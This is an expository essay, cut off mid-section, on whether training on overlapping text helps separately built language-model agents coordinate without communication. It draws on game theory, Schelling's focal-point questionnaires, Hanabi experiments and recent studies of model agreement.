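# Shared human culture as an analogy for shared pretraining in agent coordination

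## The argument from shared culture to shared training data

People who share a culture can often coordinate without discussing it first. Large language models are AI systems that learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers now use them to build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking meetings and editing files. Agents from different developers increasingly have to work together. Because their models learned from much the same writing, some people expect them to coordinate the way members of one culture do.

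Suppose two agents, built by different companies, must each enter a time for the same meeting in their own user's calendar, and they cannot exchange messages. Ten slots suit everybody. If both agents chose at random, they would match one time in ten. To do better, they need something in common that steers them toward the same slots. Two people in one office could rely on shared culture, such as the habit of starting meetings on the hour and a dislike of Friday afternoons. The agents might rely on their training text in the same way.

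### Coordination games and conventions

Game theorists call this kind of situation a coordination game. It has several workable outcomes, and each party's best action depends on what the others do. With only two slots, the payoffs look like this:

| | B enters 10:00 | B enters 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters 10:00** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A enters 14:00** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Two of the four cells are good outcomes, and both are Nash equilibria because neither agent can gain by switching alone. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one of these cells to the other. Some coordination games reward different actions instead of matching ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the example of a dropped phone call, where one person has to call back and the other has to wait.

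Miscoordination occurs when parties want to choose compatible actions but fail to do so. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat it as the simplest way for a group of AI agents to fail, and they explain why making each agent better on its own does not solve it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a designer can perfect an agent in isolation, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Coordination games offer no such guarantee. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work, but only if all drivers use the same side.

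A convention settles the matter on real roads. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969. On his definition, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions, and everyone prefers full conformity as long as nearly everyone conforms. There must also be an incompatible regularity that everyone would have preferred to follow if nearly everyone had followed it. All of this must be common knowledge in the group, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Critics have disputed nearly every clause. Tyler Burge, for example, denied that members of the group need to know that an alternative exists.

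The part about expectation matters most for AI agents. Suppose two models both answer "10:00" most of the time, purely from a habit learned from text. Their answers would usually match, and their calendars would look as though they were following a convention. But neither choice would depend on any expectation about the other agent, so the habit would persist even if the partner were known to prefer 14:00.

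Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, its corpus. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, such as how it follows instructions and works through problems. Companies take much of their pretraining text from the same public sources, but each has its own post-training methods. Any common culture among their models would therefore come mostly from pretraining.

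### Agents that share no culture

That hope looks most reasonable when compared with an older kind of agent that learned from no human text. Researchers trained these agents by self-play, in which an agent repeatedly plays a game with copies of itself and adjusts until the team scores well.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) showed that self-play can prepare an agent badly for partners it hasn't trained with. In its simplest example, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, because matching there scores more than matching on the 0.9 lever. A separately trained agent will usually settle on a different 1-point lever, so the two score 1/9 on average,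 about 0.11. Strangers would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, which both can identify because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

In symbols, self-play looks for the pair of policies (rules for acting) with the highest expected score $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Hu and colleagues proposed maximising this instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling of whatever can be swapped without changing the game, such as the nine equal levers. Under this rule, called Other-Play, an agent cannot count on its partner to break ties the same way it does.

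The next experiments used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players score up to 25 points by laying cards in order, using a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Because hints are scarce, good teams use them to convey more than their literal meaning. The table gives average scores for agents playing with their training partner and with separately trained agents of the same type.

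| Training method | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had developed private codes. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another training run took the same hint as a signal to play its second card.

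The fall from 23.97 to 2.52 needs careful interpretation because the strangers in that row differed in network design as well as in the random start of training. A self-play agent from earlier work, which Hu and colleagues picked for its good record with strangers, averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random start. The extra task of predicting whether a card was playable, used alone, improved play with strangers more than Other-Play alone did.

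A bigger limit on what this experiment can show about culture is that its designers deliberately excluded it. They point out that people who must find each other in New York can use focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone, and that focal points depend on labels whose meaning comes from a shared past. Their own setting has no such labels. The Hanabi scores therefore show how agents perform with almost nothing in common, but not how much a common corpus would help.

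### Hanabi since 2020

Later work tried other ways to prevent private codes. Off-belief learning trains first-level agents to take their partners' past moves only at face value, and lets each higher level read more into them. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, used these levels to measure conventions directly. For every card played, they computed the chance of failure from the hints and visible cards alone, then compared it with how often plays failed. Plays failed less often than predicted, by 1.57 percentage points for level 1 agents, 21.68 for level 5 agents, and 26.16 for human players on a public game site. The humans still scored lower than level 5 agents, averaging 18.52 points against 24.16. Their extra margin came mostly from a kind of hint that agents didn't learn to use at any level, which points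 to a card other than the ones it touches.

These humans learned their conventions from a community of players that writes them down and teaches them, not from the general culture. Hanabi is an awkward but useful case because a language model's training data could include those written conventions.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi. Mixed teams scored between what the weaker and stronger models scored with copies of themselves. Nothing like the self-play collapse appeared, which is probably the best evidence Hanabi offers for the inference. Another possible explanation is that the models use few conventions. Such agents also mix well because they have little to disagree about, and level 1 of off-belief learning works on this principle. The best models averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, below most experienced humans.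 They may have been taking hints close to face value, but the scores alone cannot show whether they were.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, ran a reduced version of Hanabi and traced most failures to mismatched assumptions about conventions. In a common case, the agent receiving a hint assumed the "Good Touch Principle", a convention under which every hinted card is one that the team will play, but the agent giving the hint did not. Both agents may well have encountered the principle in pretraining, but an agent can know that a convention exists without knowing whether its partner is following it.

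### The inference in four lines

Written out, the argument from culture runs as follows.

1. Among people, a shared culture reduces miscoordination.
2. It does so by giving people common expectations about what others will do.
3. Pretraining on largely the same corpus gives separately built models the same expectations.
4. Therefore pretraining on largely the same corpus reduces miscoordination between agents built on those models.

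Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. The four lines are a reconstruction from claims that appear separately and are more modest than the full argument.

Hammond and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They observe that developers now derive many systems from one base model, and suggest that such systems may find it easier to reason about one another. But systems derived from a single model have much more in common than two companies' models that happen to have learned from the same web pages. Hammond and colleagues are more hopeful about communication. They expect the models' language skills to simplify many coordination problems, and see the remaining danger mainly where agents have no time to talk or where talking costs too much.

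*Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) offers something like line 3. It describes using a language model to work out which members of a team should attend to which others, and attributes the method's power to what people have already written about roles, strategy and teamwork. In that design, though, the language model provides a starting point for a separate learning algorithm. Two models could also both have learned a great deal about teamwork and still propose different team structures.

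Other researchers give reasons to doubt line 3. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models in games without communication. The models often matched or outperformed people, which favours the inference. But they failed repeatedly where the obvious answer depended on subtle cultural context, and Aharon and colleagues warn against assuming that models share humans' cultural and perceptual background. Hayler and colleagues found two models that disagreed in a game where one agent sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a lamp. Gemini 3 Pro decided that a lit lamp meant "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog" and called that the natural convention. The reasoning of both models shows an expectation about the partner, but the two expectations differed.

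Post-training can also undo any coordination that shared pretraining provides. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5, one on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull over to the right) and one on Indian rules (pull over to the left). In simulated traffic, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, despite their identical pretraining. Without the fine-tuning, 2 of 40 runs failed. This was a small experiment with an old model, and the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the result doesn't show how often real developers' post-training will conflict.

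Line 4 describes only a reduction compared with agents that have no common corpus. Someone could accept it and still want an agreed naming scheme before letting two companies' agents write to the same folder.

### How to test an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy has a source, here people who share a culture, and a target, here models that share a training corpus. The premises are that the two have some features in common and that the source has a further feature. The conclusion is that the target plausibly has that further feature too.

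Counting similarities is a poor test of an analogy, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse called the likenesses between source and target horizontal relations, and the relations among features within each domain vertical relations. She held that an argument from analogy is good only if the vertical relations are causal, meaning that the features the two domains share must be causes of the result in the source. The argument fails if the target lacks something essential to that causal connection. Paul Bartha relaxed these conditions because they would rule out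 good analogies in mathematics. He requires a prior association, meaning a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the result, and potential for generalisation, meaning that no critical difference blocks the same connection in the target.

Hesse's two-column layout makes it easier to see where the argument from culture is exposed.

| People with a common culture | Models with a common corpus |
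|---|---|
| Learn from overlapping stories, customs and writing | Learn from overlapping text |
| Expect others in the group to act in familiar ways | Can describe what people usually do; may or may not expect it of another model |
| Learn partly by dealing with one another, and pay for mismatches | Have no partner during pretraining |
| Miscoordinate less | To be tested |

The likeness in the first row makes the analogy appealing, but it does not produce coordination on its own. Line 2 of the argument attributes coordination to the second row, where the evidence on models is mixed. The third row contains the most obvious candidate for a critical difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis expected people who break a convention to meet reproach or distrust, and pretraining has no counterpart to that. How much this matters depends on the task. Two agents might agree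 on 10:00 without either having faced consequences for missing a meeting, but it is harder to see how an agent would learn without consequences to check whether a stranger has understood it.

Even a sound analogy may only show that an idea is worth testing. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electrical fluid he studied in his laboratory, asked whether lightning was also attracted to metal points, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." Researchers can easily test whether shared pretraining helps language models coordinate, and they have begun to do so.

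### Language models as cultural technologies

One view of language models seems at first to supply the support that the argument lacks. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should stop thinking of large models primarily as intelligent agents and see them as a technology for using information that other people have accumulated, comparable to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, 2026) restates the position, calling it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making and comparing them with libraries and languages.

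If this is right, a model does carry culture, which gives line 3 part of the support it needs. But shared content doesn't ensure shared choices, since two people can borrow different books from the same library. A railway timetable coordinates people much better because everyone reads the same departure time. Models from two companies resemble timetables that two publishers compiled from overlapping sources, which may or may not agree on a train's departure time. Languages and markets do coordinate people, but through constant use by people who respond to one another, which pretraining doesn't include.

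We also can't predict from this view how a model will behave once a developer connects it to a calendar and lets it act. The meeting depends on both companies' software entering the same time, such as 10:00 or 14:00, whether or not the software counts as an "agent" in a full philosophical sense.

### What culture does for coordination

"Culture" in line 1 covers several different aids to coordination. Shared training data could supply some of them without the others, so each needs to be tested separately.

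- Culture makes certain options stand out. For agents, the training text would have to make the same option stand out in separately built models, and post-training would have to leave that alone.
- It gives people grounds for thinking that others know what they know. Two models can contain the same fact while neither has any basis for relying on the other to use it.
- It tells people which of several rival conventions is in force. A driver in Delhi knows which country she is in. A corpus contains the rules for Delhi and for Denver together, and the agent has to work out from the situation which of them its partner is following.
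- Some problems, like the dropped phone call, require people to do different things, and culture can assign the parts. Identical expectations are no help if they lead both parties to call back.
- People who deal with each other repeatedly build new conventions where the old ones run out. Pretraining gives a model many written records of people doing this, which is not the same as having done it with the partner at hand.
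- They also notice misunderstandings and repair them, so an initial mismatch need not ruin the outcome. An agent would have to detect that its partner had read a message differently, and then do something about it before acting.

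## How shared culture helps people choose alike without talking

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling sent out a questionnaire in which people had to match the choices of a partner they could not talk to. In one question they had to guess where to meet somebody in New York City, knowing that the other person was guessing too. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When they also had to guess the time, nearly everyone chose noon.

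Schelling (1980) reported these answers in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and used them to explain how people settle on a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she thinks he will go, which depends on where he thinks she will go, and so on. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

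### What Schelling's respondents chose

Most of the other questions were more abstract. In each one, respondents won a prize if their answers matched.

| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three, with 7 just ahead of 100 |
| Tick one of the sixteen squares in a grid | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner |
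| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name an amount of money, to be won if all name it | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 split it evenly |

Another question listed the results of a first ballot, in which Robinson had 29 votes and Jones 28, with three candidates behind them. Respondents would earn a reward for voting with the majority on the second ballot, and 20 of 22 chose Robinson. Schelling also wrote a version in which Jones and Robinson tied, to show how hard it would be to coordinate when no candidate led, but 16 of 18 respondents voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list.

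Schelling thought that a focal point usually has to be unique as well as prominent. A house may be the most noticeable thing on a map, but if there are three similar houses, two people who both head for a house have only one chance in three of meeting. He tried a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

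He called his respondents an "unscientific sample". About 40 people answered most of the questions, and only eight tried the map closest to the one he printed. He suspected that the Grand Central result reflected his recruiting in New Haven, Connecticut. The main weakness, which a larger sample would not have fixed, is that everyone was trying to match. If 36 of 42 people would say "heads" from habit even when not trying to match, the coin question shows only that they share the habit.

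### Picking an answer and matching a partner

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, added the missing comparison by asking one group to pick any answer to each question and another to try to match an unseen partner's answers. Any extra agreement in the second group must come from the attempt to match. That group most often chose John as a boy's name and Ford as a car maker. A companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta, 1994), tested the hypothesis that players draw on shared ideas of what stands out. The options in its games differed only in their labels, so the payoffs could not help players choose between them.

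To compare groups, researchers need a measure of agreement. The usual one is the coordination index:

$$c = \frac{\sum_g m_g(m_g - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $m_g$ is the number of people who chose option $g$, and $N$ is the number of people in the group. The index is the probability that two different people drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If 7 of 10 people say heads and 3 say tails, the index is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 48/90, or 0.53. That is barely above the 0.5 expected from coin tosses, even though 70% of the group gave the same answer. Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails give 0.75. For his grid, the index is at least 0.34, compared with 0.06 if people had ticked squares at random.

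Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, used this index in an experiment with 100 students at the University of East Anglia, in Norwich. The students tried to match an anonymous partner in 16 categories. For eight categories they could write anything, and for the other eight they chose from a list of five. The free answers varied a great deal in how well they matched:

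| Category | Most common free answer | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | Football | 0.85 |
| Flowers | Rose | 0.53 |
| Car makers | Ford | 0.42 |
| Drinks | Coke | 0.25 |
| Positive numbers | 1 | 0.18 |

Choosing from a list did not make matching easier, even though it gave students fewer options. The average index was 0.45 for free answers and 0.41 for choices from a list, where random choice would give 0.20. Each list contained the five most popular answers from a pilot, so obscure answers were already excluded. The index for flowers fell from 0.53 with free answers to 0.35 with the list. Metals were the only category in which students clearly did better with the list.

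### Three routes to a match

Two people may both write "rose" for different reasons. Each may like roses, or each may prefer orchids but expect the other to like roses. They may also have ignored preferences and looked for a rule that picks out one flower, such as "write the best-known one".

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues collected data that help separate these routes. Nine months later, they gave 198 students at the same university the same categories and told them which rule to apply. Students first named, for example, their own favourite in each category, and later guessed what a randomly chosen student had named, with money at stake. The table shows how often two people would match if both followed the same rule, averaged over the categories.

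| What both people do | Free answer | List of five |
|---|---|---|
| Name their own favourite | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Guess the other's favourite | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Name the best-known option | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Guess what the other would call best known | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Try to match (the earlier experiment) | 0.45 | 0.41 |

When people can give any answer, naming their own favorite is a poor way to match. Guessing the other person's favorite works more than twice as well, because people's tastes differ more than their beliefs about which taste is common. Naming the best-known option works better still, and produces matches at close to the rate students reached when they tried to match without being told how.

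That doesn't prove they used this rule. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues estimated which mixture of seven rules would best reproduce the students' choices. For free answers, about a third of the weight went to naming the best-known option, another third to giving a typical example, and none to choosing a favourite. When students chose from a list, favourites took about a third of the weight. Seeing five options may have tempted students to choose the one they liked. This could help to explain why the lists did worse, although the estimated mixtures, which predict indices of 0.406 and 0.403, reproduce very little of the gap. Students who had a list matched much less often than they would have if all of them had named the best-known option.

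The experiment also tested a rule that Schelling's examples suggest, choosing the odd one out. When two people both guessed what the other would call the odd one out, they matched about half the time if they chose from a list, but only one time in ten if they could give any answer. Which item is odd depends on what else a person has in mind, and only a list guarantees that both people are considering the same items. The rule could help two calendar programs that know they are choosing among the same ten slots, but it would be much less useful to two programs that each had to invent a name for a shared folder.

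### Reasoning in levels or as a team

Economists disagree about how people get from knowing that roses are popular to writing "rose". One theory is that people reason in levels. A level 0 player ignores the partner and chooses at random or takes whatever appeals. A level 1 player expects the partner to be at level 0 and gives the best reply to that. A level 2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level 0 players lean towards roses, players at every higher level will write "rose". Each of them only has to guess what someone who thinks one step less would do, so they don't need an endless chain of expectations.

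In the rival theory, team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?", looks for the rule that would give the best result if both followed it, and does her own part. In standard game theory, a player asks only what is best for her, given what the other will do. She can't answer that in a matching game until she has reason to expect the other player to make one choice over another. A team reasoner avoids this problem by evaluating both players' choices together.

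Both theories predict roses, so researchers have to find cases where their predictions differ. One such case is a choice among glass, diamond, emerald and sapphire. If most people would pick diamond when they had no partner to think about, then level 1 players and everyone above them will also say "diamond". A team reasoner may instead choose glass, because it is the only item on the list that isn't a gem.

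Hargreaves Heap and colleagues cite experiments by Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) and by Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) that give some support to the idea that people choose the odd one out. People trying to match chose glass from that list. From Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, they chose Mannheim, the only city that isn't a capital. This is hard to explain if players just predict each other's unthinking choices. But Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues also found that choices in their coordination games correlated with the favourites people later named in a questionnaire, which fits reasoning in levels better. And in the Norwich experiment, where the lists weren't designed to contain an obvious odd one out, naming the odd item would have beaten random choice in only 6 of 16 categories. People seem to use the rule only when a list is built for it.

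*Focal Points Revisited*, a later paper by Bardsley and Ule, used games that separate team reasoning from a simpler explanation, that each player gives the best reply to a partner who chooses completely at random. The results were inconsistent with the simpler explanation. A version of the level theory in which level 0 players have leanings, such as a liking for roses, could still be right.

People may also switch between the two kinds of reasoning. Suppose two players earn 10 each if both choose A or both choose B, and 9 each if both choose C. A and B differ only in an arbitrary order that each player sees differently. A level 1 player, who expects a partner to choose at random, picks A or B, and so does a level 2 player, who expects a level 1 partner. Two such players match half the time and earn 5 each on average. Two team reasoners would choose C and earn 9 each. Faillo, Smerilli and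 Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with this kind of structure, in which one of three outcomes is always best for a team. They found that players were less inclined to reason as a team when both would have earned more at the other outcomes, as in this example, and more inclined to do so when the team's best outcome also gave the more equal payoffs.

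The lever game from the Hanabi research poses the same problem, and on this evidence people may be rather bad at choosing the 0.9 lever. So human reasoning about partners isn't a uniform standard for judging agents.

### When the players want different things

In nearly all the matching tasks so far, both players preferred the same outcomes. Schelling believed that focal points would still work when players' interests partly conflicted, because a player who holds out for a better option gets nothing. He tested this with a version of the coin question. If both players said heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both said tails, the prizes were reversed. Sixteen of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players chose heads. Schelling pointed out that they did substantially better than chance, and that if every player had tried for the $3, none would have won anything.

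His numbers are less encouraging than he made them sound. With those choices an A and a B match with probability

$$\frac{16}{22}\cdot\frac{15}{22} + \frac{6}{22}\cdot\frac{7}{22} \approx 0.58$$

With equal prizes the figure was 0.75, and coin tossing gives 0.50. Unequal prizes removed about two-thirds of the advantage provided by the word "heads". The A players could expect $1.66 each. The B players could expect $1.25 each, the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. In this small sample, only the A players, whom the focal point favoured, benefited from it.

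Players coordinated much better when the focal point was stronger. Three players, A, B and C, each wrote the three letters in some order. If all three orders agreed, the player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Nine of 12 A players, 10 of 12 B players and 14 of 16 C players wrote ABC, so a random trio would agree about 55% of the time. Three people who chose their orders at random would agree less than 3% of the time. Most C players followed alphabetical order although it gave them the smallest prize.

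*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested the point more systematically. In one task, according to the instructions in its web appendix, people imagined playing with a University of Chicago student. Both players had to choose between the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, each would get $100 if they matched on either building. In the other, matching on the Sears Tower would give Player 1 $100 and Player 2 $110, and matching on the AT&T Building would give the reverse. In a second task, students played in class for real money and chose between X and Y. A match paid each player $5 in the equal version. In the unequal version, one player got $5 and the other $6, and the letter determined who got more. Some students saw the unequal amounts without the letters, so that the researchers could compare behaviour with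 and without a label.

Crawford and colleagues found that when payoffs were equal, people often coordinated by choosing the label that stood out. With even tiny differences in payoffs, the labels lost much of their effect and miscoordination became common.

The level theory shows how an extra dollar can do this. Suppose that once the amounts differ, players think about the money and ignore the letters. A level 1 player expects her partner to choose at random, so she picks the option that pays her $6. A level 2 player expects her partner to reason like a level 1 player, so she picks the option that pays her partner more. Two players at the same level therefore choose different options, and only a mixed pair matches. If a share $v$ of players are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, the match probability is $2v(1-v)$, which is never above one half. People who would easily have agreed on X for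 equal money now match no more often than if they had chosen at random.

This matters for agents that act for different users. In the calendar example, all ten slots suited everyone. But if one user slightly prefers the morning and the other the afternoon, the situation resembles the $5 and $6 game, and we can't infer much from the result for equal payoffs.

### What culture contributes

Grand Central Station was a short-lived focal point. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling explained why his respondents had chosen it. Most students in New England then attended men's or women's colleges, so couples often met in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. Students he asked in later years almost never gave that answer. They no longer had the habit of meeting dates at the station, but there is no reason to think they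 were worse at reasoning about one another.

Similarly, in a single experiment, the Norwich students most often named London when they could name any city, but most often chose Norwich from a list that contained both. London is far better known, but these students were playing with people at their own university. Schelling made much the same point about people lost on a plain. Anybody might head for the centre of a circular plain, but only mathematicians would expect to find each other at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

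Having more in common isn't always an advantage, though. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) reported that social closeness can help, harm or make no difference when people try to solve pure coordination problems.

The Norwich figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the human effect comes from culture and how much from reasoning about a partner. Students who wrote down their favourites would match 12% of the time, which is roughly the rate that common tastes produce on their own. Students who were trying to match a partner matched 45% of the time. Most of the human effect on these questions therefore appears only when people know they have a partner to match.

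But they needed shared knowledge as well as reasoning to gain those 33 points. However well a student reasons, choosing "Tesco" as the best-known supermarket requires knowing British supermarkets and assuming that the partner knows them too. Culture matters less when one option stands out because of the situation itself, as with the only house on the map or the leader of the first ballot. Even there, the 16 people who broke a tie by voting for Jones relied on the habit of reading a list from the top.

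For the same reason, a test of language models needs something like Mehta and colleagues' picking group. Two models that both answer "rose" may just share a habit. If they match more often when told they have a partner, they are probably doing some of what the Norwich students did.

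## Whether shared training text makes separately built models choose alike

Language models answer "rose" even more often than the Norwich students did. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name a flower in one word, up to eight times each, and 92% of the answers were "rose". "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, as did "hammer" for tools. When the models were asked simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

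The census shows a strong common habit among these models, but not whether it comes from shared text. None of the models had a partner to match, so the census also doesn't show whether the habit would help two agents that needed to give the same answer.

### From training text to one answer

A model's training text might make it more likely to answer "Name a tree" with "oak" than with "elm". Post-training changes these probabilities, often concentrating them on fewer answers. The software then picks an answer at random according to the probabilities (called sampling), so even two copies of one model can answer differently.

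If two developers' corpora overlap heavily, their models should have similar probabilities after pretraining. But the models don't necessarily choose the most common word. The top answer was also the most frequent English word among the answers given in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 answers for vegetables were "carrot" and only 4 answers were "potato". Across categories, the top answer took 63% of answers on average, compared with the 12% expected if the models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency.

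Nobody outside the companies that build these models knows how much their training data overlaps, though early papers gave a rough idea. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 and Meta's 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model both listed filtered copies of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the largest source of training text, along with Wikipedia and books. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built its dataset. A few open projects, such as OLMo, still publish their training data.

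Researchers who study convergence between models mostly assume that the models' training text overlaps. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives training on a similar corpus as a reason to expect good coordination, but doesn't measure the similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different developers' models write similar answers, and called the causes unclear because the training details are proprietary. Even a list of sources wouldn't show how similar the training text is, because two companies can start from the same archive, discard different pages, repeat different texts and add different private data.

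### Match probability

The chance that two models choose the same option is their match probability. If the first model gives option $i$ probability $p_i$ and the second gives it $q_i$, and each samples separately, then

$$M = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Suppose two calendar agents, each running a different model, must each pick one of three slots. The first model's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second's are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). They match with probability 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. Both models favour the first slot, so they would match every time if each always took its most likely option.

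Now suppose the second model's probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). If both models sample, they match with probability 0.21 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.34. If each model always took its most likely option, they would never match, because the first would enter the first slot and the second would enter the second slot.

A little algebra separates the two things that cause mismatches:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

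The first term is how often each model would match a copy of itself, averaged over the two models, and is 0.50 in both examples. The second term is the loss from the models' different preferences, which is 0.01 in the first example and 0.16 in the second. So in the first example nearly all the mismatches come from random sampling, and a developer could remove them by making the models less random.

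Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. For a single-word answer, temperature $T$ replaces each $p_i$ with $p_i^{1/T}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lowering the temperature makes a match more likely if the models already agree on a favourite, and less likely if they don't. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the match probability in the first example from 49% to about 73%, but lowers it in the second from 34% to about 24%.

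The temperature setting also doesn't always take effect. Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should produce nearly the same answer every time, but 47 of the 105 models as served showed no reduction in the spread of their answers. The 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

### Multiple-choice tests with human scores to compare

Aharon and colleagues gave models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. For each question, a model had to pick any option, guess a partner's choice, or try to match a partner. Aharon and colleagues ran every question 90 times, using three random orders of the options.

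The score multiplies the coordination index by the number of options, so random choice gives 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question gives 5. The table shows average scores for people, three pooled Llama models and two pooled Qwen models.

| Questions and task | People | Llama (Meta) | Qwen (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick any | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, try to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
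| Nottingham, pick any | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, try to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed little when they picked freely and much more when they tried to match. The models already agreed often when picking freely, and trying to match raised their agreement only a little. Each column also pools models from a single developer, so the figures overstate agreement between separately built models. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, people were clearly better than the models at matching one another on the Nottingham questions.

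In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, often explaining that another language model would probably do the same. This strategy fails when two models see the options in different orders. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, the models switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They then matched each other about as often as people had, but a model that chose Ontario would still not have matched a person who chose Florida.

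More reasoning didn't help. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote long justifications and then took the first option anyway. When prompted to think like somebody from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 from a list of years, because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. People guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000.

That cultural prompt raised the average scores. On the matching task, Qwen's score rose from 1.92 to 2.80 for Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 for Nottingham. But every model received the same prompt, so the experimenters had already done some of the coordinating. Two companies would have to agree on the wording before using the same method.

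In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests built from simple games, models also mostly chose the first-listed option in plain coordination games. This habit helps the calendar agents if both programs list the ten slots by time. If one lists them by time and the other by its user's preferences, it could send the agents to different slots. *GT-HarmBench* also included games in which both players wanted to match but preferred different options. The models matched in 47% of those cases, slightly below the 50% expected if both players chose at random. This resembles what happened to Crawford and colleagues' students once the payoffs became unequal.

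### Open questions and different developers

Ballestero and colleagues ran the most informative test so far, because they included both a picking group and pairs of different models. They put 12 open questions, such as "name a city in the world", to 16 models 50 times each, and to 301 people in the United States. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, and others had to match an unseen partner. (A third group had to avoid matching.)

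| Pair | Picking any answer | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% |

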